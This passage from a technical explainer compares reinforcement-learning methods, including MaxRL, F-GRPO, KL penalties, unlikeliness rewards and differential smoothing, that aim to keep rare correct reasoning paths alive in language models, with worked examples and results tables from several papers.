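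A single correct sample is a noisy guide to what makes answers to that question correct. MaxRL weights that sample eight times as heavily as the plain mean does, which multiplies the variance of its contribution by 64. The useful signal also grows eightfold, so the estimate for that question is no less reliable. But in a batch of many questions, the noisiest groups now contribute much more to the total.

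In the MaxRL maze experiments, some runs with only four samples per question and small batches collapsed, possibly because of noisy gradients. The researchers therefore used batches of 256 mazes for that comparison. Training was more stable with more samples per question.

Zheng concludes that log-likelihood is an important reference point but not always the best choice. The best $\gamma$ depends on which measure one wants to improve, how easily each question's pass rate moves, and how noisy the estimates are. His argument is theoretical, but the MaxRL experiments partly test it because they include a run on $\sqrt{p}$, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0.5$. MaxRL beat that run by about 20 points at pass@2048 on GSM8K, so in that case the stronger emphasis on hard questions helped more than the noise hurt.

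A single correct sample may also be a lucky guess. If a model cannot solve a question but guesses the answer 1% of the time, all of its rewarded samples contain faulty reasoning. The plain mean gives that question a weight of 1, and log-likelihood gives it a weight of 100. A checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers would cause the same problem. Wen and colleagues' theorem still applies to each question where sound reasoning succeeds more often than faulty reasoning, but log-likelihood shifts training toward questions where sound reasoning may be absent. Hard-to-guess answers and strict checkers therefore matter more for MaxRL than for the plain mean.

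### When every attempt has to succeed

Some uses call for the opposite of pass@k, with more weight on questions the model already usually gets right. Suppose a program sends a model eight similar requests and fails if any answer is wrong. Its chance of success is $p^8$, and the weight on each question is $8p^7$, which is the pass@8 weight with $p$ and $1-p$ swapped. This weight is 3.83 at a pass rate of 90% and 0.0000008 at 10%.

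Raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% lifts this program's chance of success from 43% to 92%. It also adds 9 percentage points to the mean reward, but only about a millionth of a percentage point to pass@8. Training on pass@8 therefore removes almost all the incentive for the reliability this program needs. Training on $p^8$ would restore that incentive, but it would hardly help on questions the model seldom solves, so it makes sense only for a model that is already right most of the time.

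## Filters, penalties and bonuses that protect rare correct solutions

Pass@k training and MaxRL change how much each question counts, but they give every correct sample on a given question the same reward, so a rare correct path still becomes less likely relative to the common one. Other methods try to preserve the rare path with filters, penalties or bonuses. These methods may also encourage unusual responses that are wrong, and they may make the model less accurate when it gives a single answer.

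### A cap on likely paths

Bu and colleagues propose their first remedy within the tree model, where $M$ is the number of likely next steps from each state. Training discards any sampled path whose probability is already above $(1-\epsilon)/M$. According to Corollary 3.3, every hard valid path then ends up with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)/M$, instead of near zero. With $\frac{M}{1-\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$ samples, such a model has at least a $1-\epsilon$ chance of solving any instance that has a correct path. For $M=10$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, this takes 32 samples.

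The corollary can't hold for every task it covers. Under the theorem, the number of hard valid paths can be any fixed multiple of $M$, such as $2M$. But $2M$ paths can't each have a probability close to $1/M$, because their probabilities would add up to nearly 2.

The simulation tested this cap and a KL penalty. The table shows percentages of generated paths on Task 1, and the last column shows accuracy weighted by each path's share.

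| Training | Easy | Hard | Invalid | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.67 | 8.07 | 70.27 | 17 |
| REINFORCE | 94.33 | 3.43 | 2.23 | 69 |
| Cap on likely paths | 49.62 | 17.42 | 32.97 | 38 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 46.47 | 16.27 | 37.27 | 36 |

Both remedies doubled the share of hard paths. But easy paths were still about 2.9 times as common as hard ones, compared with 2.7 times in the base model, so the remedies roughly kept the original proportions rather than favouring rare reasoning. At least a third of the paths were still invalid, and the final pass rate was little more than half of REINFORCE's. Pass@30 on this task hardly differed between methods, so the hard paths that remained solved few extra instances.

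The benefit is larger on Task 2. The share of its easy path fell to 1.52% under REINFORCE, but was 30.63% with the cap and 54.18% with the KL penalty. The 54.18% figure is suspicious because the share should stay below about 45%. Training on Task 1 doesn't change the first step from Task 2's question, which has a probability of 10/11, and can only lower the probability of the last step, which starts at one half.

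Bu and colleagues present the corollary as support for a filter that practitioners already use. DAPO, the 2025 variant of GRPO, drops questions whose samples are all correct or all wrong and samples further questions until the batch is full. Similarly, the Lean experiments by He and colleagues use a buffer that collects samples until enough of them have a nonzero advantage. Under GRPO, the dropped groups had an advantage of zero anyway, so the filter requires more sampling and makes each update less noisy, but doesn't change which paths the updates favour.

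The filter has a larger effect in a plain policy gradient without a baseline, where an all-correct group still pushes its samples up. Dropping those groups multiplies a question's weight by $1-p^{N-1}$. With eight samples, that factor is 0.52 at a pass rate of 90% and 0.07 at 99%. But it scales every correct path for the question equally, so the common one stays more likely than the rare one.

So the proof justifies a cap on the probability of any one path, which is a different rule from DAPO's. The cap wouldn't work directly on a language model's responses, because a 500-token response with an average token probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about $10^{-23}$, far below any useful cap. A program would have to recognise which responses use the same method before applying the cap.

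### What the KL penalty preserves

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy for one question has a simple form, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}}.$$

Every response that the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. Take the earlier example with a common correct path at 0.40, a rare correct path at 0.01 and a wrong response at 0.59. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula multiplies both correct paths by $e^2 \approx 7.39$ before normalising:

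| Response | Reference | Weight | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct path | 0.40 | 2.956 | 0.817 |
| Rare correct path | 0.01 | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| Wrong response | 0.59 | 0.590 | 0.163 |

The rare path doubles in probability, but the common path is still 40 times as likely. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, the wrong response almost disappears and the two correct paths end at 97.6% and 2.4%. No correct path can end below its starting probability at any $\beta$. In the unpenalised softmax run, by contrast, the rare path had fallen to 0.21% by the time the pass rate reached 99%.

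At the optimum, a weak penalty protects the rare path and barely reduces accuracy. But a real run may stop long before the optimum. A small $\beta$ pulls only weakly toward the reference proportions, and under ordinary gradient ascent the pull on a path also weakens as that path becomes less likely.

Bu and colleagues prove a similar result for their tree in Corollary 3.5. For a large enough $\beta$, of order $ML/\log(1/\epsilon')$, an instance that only hard paths solve keeps an expected reward of at least $\epsilon'$, and so do instances of other tasks. The guarantee is weak because $\epsilon'$ must be smaller than one over the number of paths from the question. With ten layers and ten likely steps from each state, there are a billion such paths.

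GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the collapse is often already present in the optimum, the distribution that training aims for. When the KL penalty is weak and correct answers all earn the same reward, this distribution can have most of its mass on a few responses. As the worked example shows, equal rewards leave the reference model's preferences among correct paths unchanged, so a path that starts a million times less likely than another stays that way. Small differences in reward make this worse. At $\beta = 0.04$, the value *DeepSeekMath* used, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by 12. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, a method that changes the target distribution so that it has several peaks.

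*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further, blaming the mean reward for the collapse and describing the KL penalty as merely opposing it. That claim is too strong for 0/1 rewards, because the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities stays constant under the replicator equation used earlier. It fits better when rewards are graded, since a slightly better response can then eventually crowd out all the others.

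*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. The common path in the example would receive 1/0.40 = 2.5 and the rare one 1/0.01 = 100, and the two would eventually become equally likely. A wrong response still receives zero, but if the checker mistakenly accepts one that appears once in 10,000 samples, that response receives 10,000.

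### Smaller updates on questions the model has nearly solved

F-GRPO, the method of Plyusov and colleagues, leaves the rewards alone. If $K$ of a question's $N$ samples are correct, it multiplies all of that question's advantages by

$$\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and eight samples, the factor is 0.94 when one sample is correct and 0.35 when seven are. In very large groups, the factor changes GRPO's weight from $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ to $1/\sqrt{p}$, so this version of F-GRPO raises the average of $2\sqrt{p}$, which is one of the concave objectives that favour coverage.

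F-GRPO can't reward an unusual wrong answer, because it never changes the sign of an advantage. It also doesn't reward a rare correct sample more than a common correct one. On a single question, it protects rare correct solutions only by slowing GRPO down near the end.

In the earlier example with Plyusov and colleagues' formula, groups of eight were the most likely to update the model without sampling the rare path. Training runs on Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with scores averaged over six mathematics benchmarks:

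| Method and group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Loss on rare solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| GRPO, 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| GRPO, 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| GRPO, 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| GRPO, 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |
| F-GRPO, 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 0.46 |

The last column shows the drop in log-probability on a fixed set of correct solutions to which the base model assigned low probability. Groups of eight had the largest drop and the lowest pass@256. F-GRPO with eight samples roughly matched GRPO with 32 at pass@256 but scored slightly lower at pass@1.

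Some of F-GRPO's benefit must come from a better balance between questions rather than from preserving alternative solutions. In a maze task that accepted only one correct sequence of moves per maze, and so had no alternatives to preserve, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 67–77% across group sizes to 76–97%.

The weighting raised average pass@256 in mathematics for all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms, by 3.9 points on average, and never lowered average pass@1. Plyusov and colleagues chose $\gamma$ separately for each combination and used 0.5 in seven of the nine.

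### Extra reward for unlikely proofs

To pay correct samples unequally, a method needs some measure of how unusual each one is. He and colleagues rank the $G$ samples for a theorem by their probability under the current model, with rank 0 for the most likely, and set

$$r_i = R(x,y_i)\left(1-\beta_{\text{rank}}\,\frac{G-\operatorname{rank}(y_i)}{G}\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{rank}} = 0.25.$$

Suppose two of eight proofs are correct, the most likely one and the least likely one. Their rewards are 0.75 and 0.97, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.42 and +2.00. Both would otherwise have had +1.73. In the softmax example, this difference would still leave the common path with about 28 times the push of the rare one, down from 40.

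The effect is much larger when most proofs succeed. If the seven most likely proofs are correct and only the least likely one fails, the most likely proof gets an advantage of +0.04 and the least likely correct one gets +0.70, compared with +0.38 each under GRPO. The bonus therefore works mainly by barely reinforcing the most likely proof. He and colleagues skip groups in which every proof succeeds or every proof fails, so the bonus applies only when a group contains both correct and incorrect proofs.

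Wrong proofs get a reward of 0 at any rank. Outside Lean, though, a lucky guess can pass the checker, and it would often be an unlikely response too. Every method that gives more reward to rare correct answers has this weakness unless something also checks the reasoning.

During one pass through the 9,600 training theorems, He and colleagues counted how many the model proved at least once in 32 attempts:

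| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two updates per batch | 8,065 |

Taking a second optimisation step on the same samples did nearly as well as the new reward. The first step can push likely proofs past GRPO's clipping limit, beyond which making them more likely brings no further gain, so the second step acts mostly on the unlikely ones. The extra step doubled the time per update, from about 70 seconds to 140. All the runs below the second row also used a KL penalty five times as strong as plain GRPO's, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the changes.

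The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the combined recipe reached 50.6% on miniF2F with 128 attempts and 88.8% on the held-out theorems, about the level that DeepSeek's own model reached with ordinary GRPO.

### A bonus for right answers only

A common way to keep variety is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading out its probability. It spreads wrong answers as well as right ones. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, separate the two cases:

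$$A_i^{\text{DS}} = \hat A_i + \begin{cases} -\gamma_p \log \pi(y_i \mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is correct,}\\ +\gamma_n \log \pi(y_i \mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so an unlikely right answer gets a large bonus and an unlikely wrong answer gets a large penalty. Of the methods here, this one deals most directly with the risk of encouraging unusual mistakes.

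The formula for the KL optimum shows why the separation matters. Keep the common path at 0.40 and the rare one at 0.01, but split the wrong response into 59 different ones at 0.01 each. Let $\beta = 0.5$, and let the bonus be −0.25 times the logarithm of a response's reference probability:

| Reward | Common path | Rare path | All wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 81.7% | 2.0% | 16.3% |
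| Bonus for every response | 41.3% | 6.5% | 52.2% |
| Bonus for correct responses | 77.9% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Bonus for correct, penalty for wrong | 85.4% | 13.5% | 1.1% |

The general bonus triples the rare path's share but makes more than half the responses wrong. Restricting the bonus to correct responses gives the rare path a larger share and raises the pass rate.

The harm from a general bonus should depend on how many correct solutions a question has. Gai and colleagues measured this on four tasks. An entropy bonus lowered pass@8 by 9% on logic puzzles averaging 1.5 correct solutions and by 6% on mathematics questions averaging 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 3.4% on a version of the Countdown arithmetic puzzle averaging 15.7.

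They attribute the loss of diversity to two biases. First, training can reinforce only the correct responses it has sampled, which are usually the likely ones. Second, each correct response gains probability in proportion to what it already had, which they call "reinforcement bias". But proportional growth leaves the ratios between correct responses unchanged, as in the worked KL example, so only the first bias reduces diversity. By their main theorem, differential smoothing can match or beat any entropy bonus in both accuracy and diversity. The second printed inequality is reversed under their own definition of diversity, presumably by mistake.

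In mathematics, differential smoothing beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points at pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points at pass@64. Gai and colleagues also drew up to 8,192 samples per question and compared both methods with the base model:

| Samples | GRPO minus base | Differential smoothing minus base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.49 | +12.73 |
| 64 | +8.75 | +8.27 |
| 1,024 | +5.14 | +6.81 |
| 8,192 | −3.80 | +1.60 |

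GRPO falls behind the base model at large sample counts, as usual, while the smoothed model beats the base model at every sample count. GRPO is slightly better than the smoothed model with 16 to 128 samples.

Probability is an imperfect measure of how unusual a solution is, because every additional token lowers a response's probability. Both this bonus and the unlikeliness reward therefore tend to give higher rewards to long correct answers, whether or not they contain a new idea.

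### The methods on one model

Plyusov and colleagues compared several of these methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with eight samples per question. The second pair of columns gives the average score on three tests outside mathematics, which cover science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following.

| Training | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@256 | Other pass@1 | Other pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
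| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 16.4 | 57.9 |
| Entropy bonus | 37.8 | 69.5 | 18.7 | 59.9 |
| KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 60.0 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 37.1 | 69.1 | 18.1 | 61.7 |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7 | 73.8 | 17.9 | 68.3 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 63.3 |

Protecting coverage reduced single-sample accuracy very little here. The worst result in mathematics is 0.2 points below GRPO, a far smaller drop than in Bu and colleagues' simulation.

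Lowering the learning rate alone recovered 5.1 points of pass@256 in mathematics, compared with 6.2 for F-GRPO and slightly under 5.1 for the unlikeliness reward. Some of these methods' gains in mathematics may therefore come from changing the model less. Outside mathematics, the lower rate recovered only 2.0 points, while F-GRPO recovered 7.4 and differential smoothing 12.4.

Only the KL penalty and differential smoothing beat the untrained model's pass@256 in mathematics, and no method did so on the other tests. The comparison covers one model, and the team that ran it included its own method, though it reports that differential smoothing had the best coverage.

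### Recognising a different method

Two responses may differ in almost every word and still solve a problem the same way. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, measure how alike responses are with a small text-embedding model, which turns each response into a list of numbers. They divide each reward by one plus the response's total similarity to the others in its group:

$$\tilde R(x,y_i) = \frac{R(x,y_i)}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} s(y_i,y_j)}.$$

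In a group of six, a correct response with a similarity of 0.9 to each of the others gets 1/5.5 = 0.18, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets 1/4 = 0.25. A wrong response with a reward of 0 stays at 0. But the denominator also includes similarities to wrong responses, so a correct response loses credit for resembling them.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 7,000 questions, the adjustment raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 54.8% to 56.7% and added about 6% to the running time. Nearly all of that gain came from answering two more AIME questions and one more AMC question correctly. With Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, average accuracy rose from 56.0% to 58.2%. These results, reported by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, show that accuracy didn't fall, but because they are for single samples, they don't show whether the model kept more correct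 methods.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, object that such signals can mistake wording for method. For $x^2-5x+6=0$, two responses that use the quadratic formula may look different because one writes out more algebra, while factoring into $(x-2)(x-3)$ is a different idea. They have a larger language model read all eight samples and group them by strategy. A sample in a group of size $f$ then gets

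$$A_i = \frac{\hat A_i}{f^{\alpha}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Suppose four of the eight samples are right, three by the formula and one by factoring. Of the four wrong samples, three use the formula and one uses an unusual method. GRPO gives each right sample an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. With $\alpha = 1$, the six formula samples get +0.17 or −0.17, the factoring sample keeps +1, and the wrong sample with the unusual method keeps −1. The method therefore weakens the penalty for common mistakes without rewarding unusual ones.

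*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) avoids that side effect. It starts from the fact that GRPO gives each recurring solution form a total credit equal to its number of samples times the shared advantage. In this example, the formula gets 3 and factoring gets 1. The paper's method, Cue-GRPO, uses cues in the text to sort only the correct samples, then redistributes credit among them. It leaves the advantages of wrong samples unchanged.

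Hu and colleagues summarise coverage by the average height of the pass@k curve from one sample up to a maximum. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME and on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, they found:

| Training | AIME, up to 64 | AIME, up to 256 | Last Exam, up to 64 | Last Exam, up to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 0.302 | 0.112 | 0.291 |
| GRPO | 0.116 | 0.273 | 0.112 | 0.273 |
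| Strategy weighting | 0.160 | 0.335 | 0.138 | 0.291 |

On the exam questions with up to 256 samples, the weighting only restored what GRPO had lost. The AIME gain is clearer, and Hu and colleagues report that pass@1 did not fall.

They also checked by hand which of the known human solution methods appeared among 32 samples on 20 AIME problems. The trained model covered more methods than its starting model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, while the starting model found two. This is rare direct evidence about methods rather than answers, although the comparison doesn't include a GRPO-trained model.

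The judge requires extra compute, since a 72-billion-parameter model sorted the responses of a 7-billion-parameter one. It also sorts responses by strategy without checking whether the reasoning is sound, so a faulty argument that reaches the right answer by luck may form its own group and get full credit.

### Several answers in one response

All these methods keep alternatives alive across separate samples. Puri and colleagues instead train the model to write $K$ different answers in one response and pay it for each correct one:

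$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in \mathcal{Y}^*],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*$ is the set of correct answers. A second answer no longer has to compete with the first for probability, because each has its own place in the response. This protects alternative answers, not alternative reasoning. Two routes to 77 would still fill only one place, though two different programs for the same task can count separately.

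The reward doesn't penalise wrong answers, so a model that knows only one good answer will fill the remaining places with guesses. Confidence estimates can label those guesses as doubtful. Puri and colleagues build on a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues, in which the model gives an answer with a confidence $q$ and earns

$$R = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the average penalty is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is smallest at $q = p$. Stating an honest confidence is therefore the best policy, and it yields an average reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. That increases with $p$, so the model also does best by giving its most probable answer. The version for several answers subtracts the average of the squared errors from the number of correct answers.

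Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on medical diagnosis (DDXPlus), trivia questions with some of the evidence removed (HotPotQA), and short programming tasks (MBPP). They drew three samples from the single-answer model. Coverage is the number of correct answers among the three, and token counts are totals for all three.

| Test | Training | Coverage | First answer correct | Tokens |
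|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Single answer | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| DDXPlus | Three answers | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| HotPotQA | Single answer | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| HotPotQA | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| MBPP | Single answer | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| MBPP | Three answers | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

Coverage rose on every test, and responses used fewer tokens because the model reasons once instead of three times. Single-answer accuracy fell by eight points in diagnosis, stayed the same on the trivia questions, and rose by 20 points in programming. The programming gain probably overstates the benefit, because the single-answer model scored below even the untrained model. When asked for several answers, the untrained model got the first one right 34% of the time.

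In diagnosis, the calibration reward brought stated confidence close to actual accuracy, as expected from its formula. For the single-answer model, the average gap between the two fell from 0.34 to 0.02, and accuracy rose from 50% to 55%. With three answers, the gap for the first answer was 0.01. On the trivia questions, the three-answer model's gap was still 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the calibrated single-answer model. The three-answer model's confidences tended to add up to 1, even though the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.
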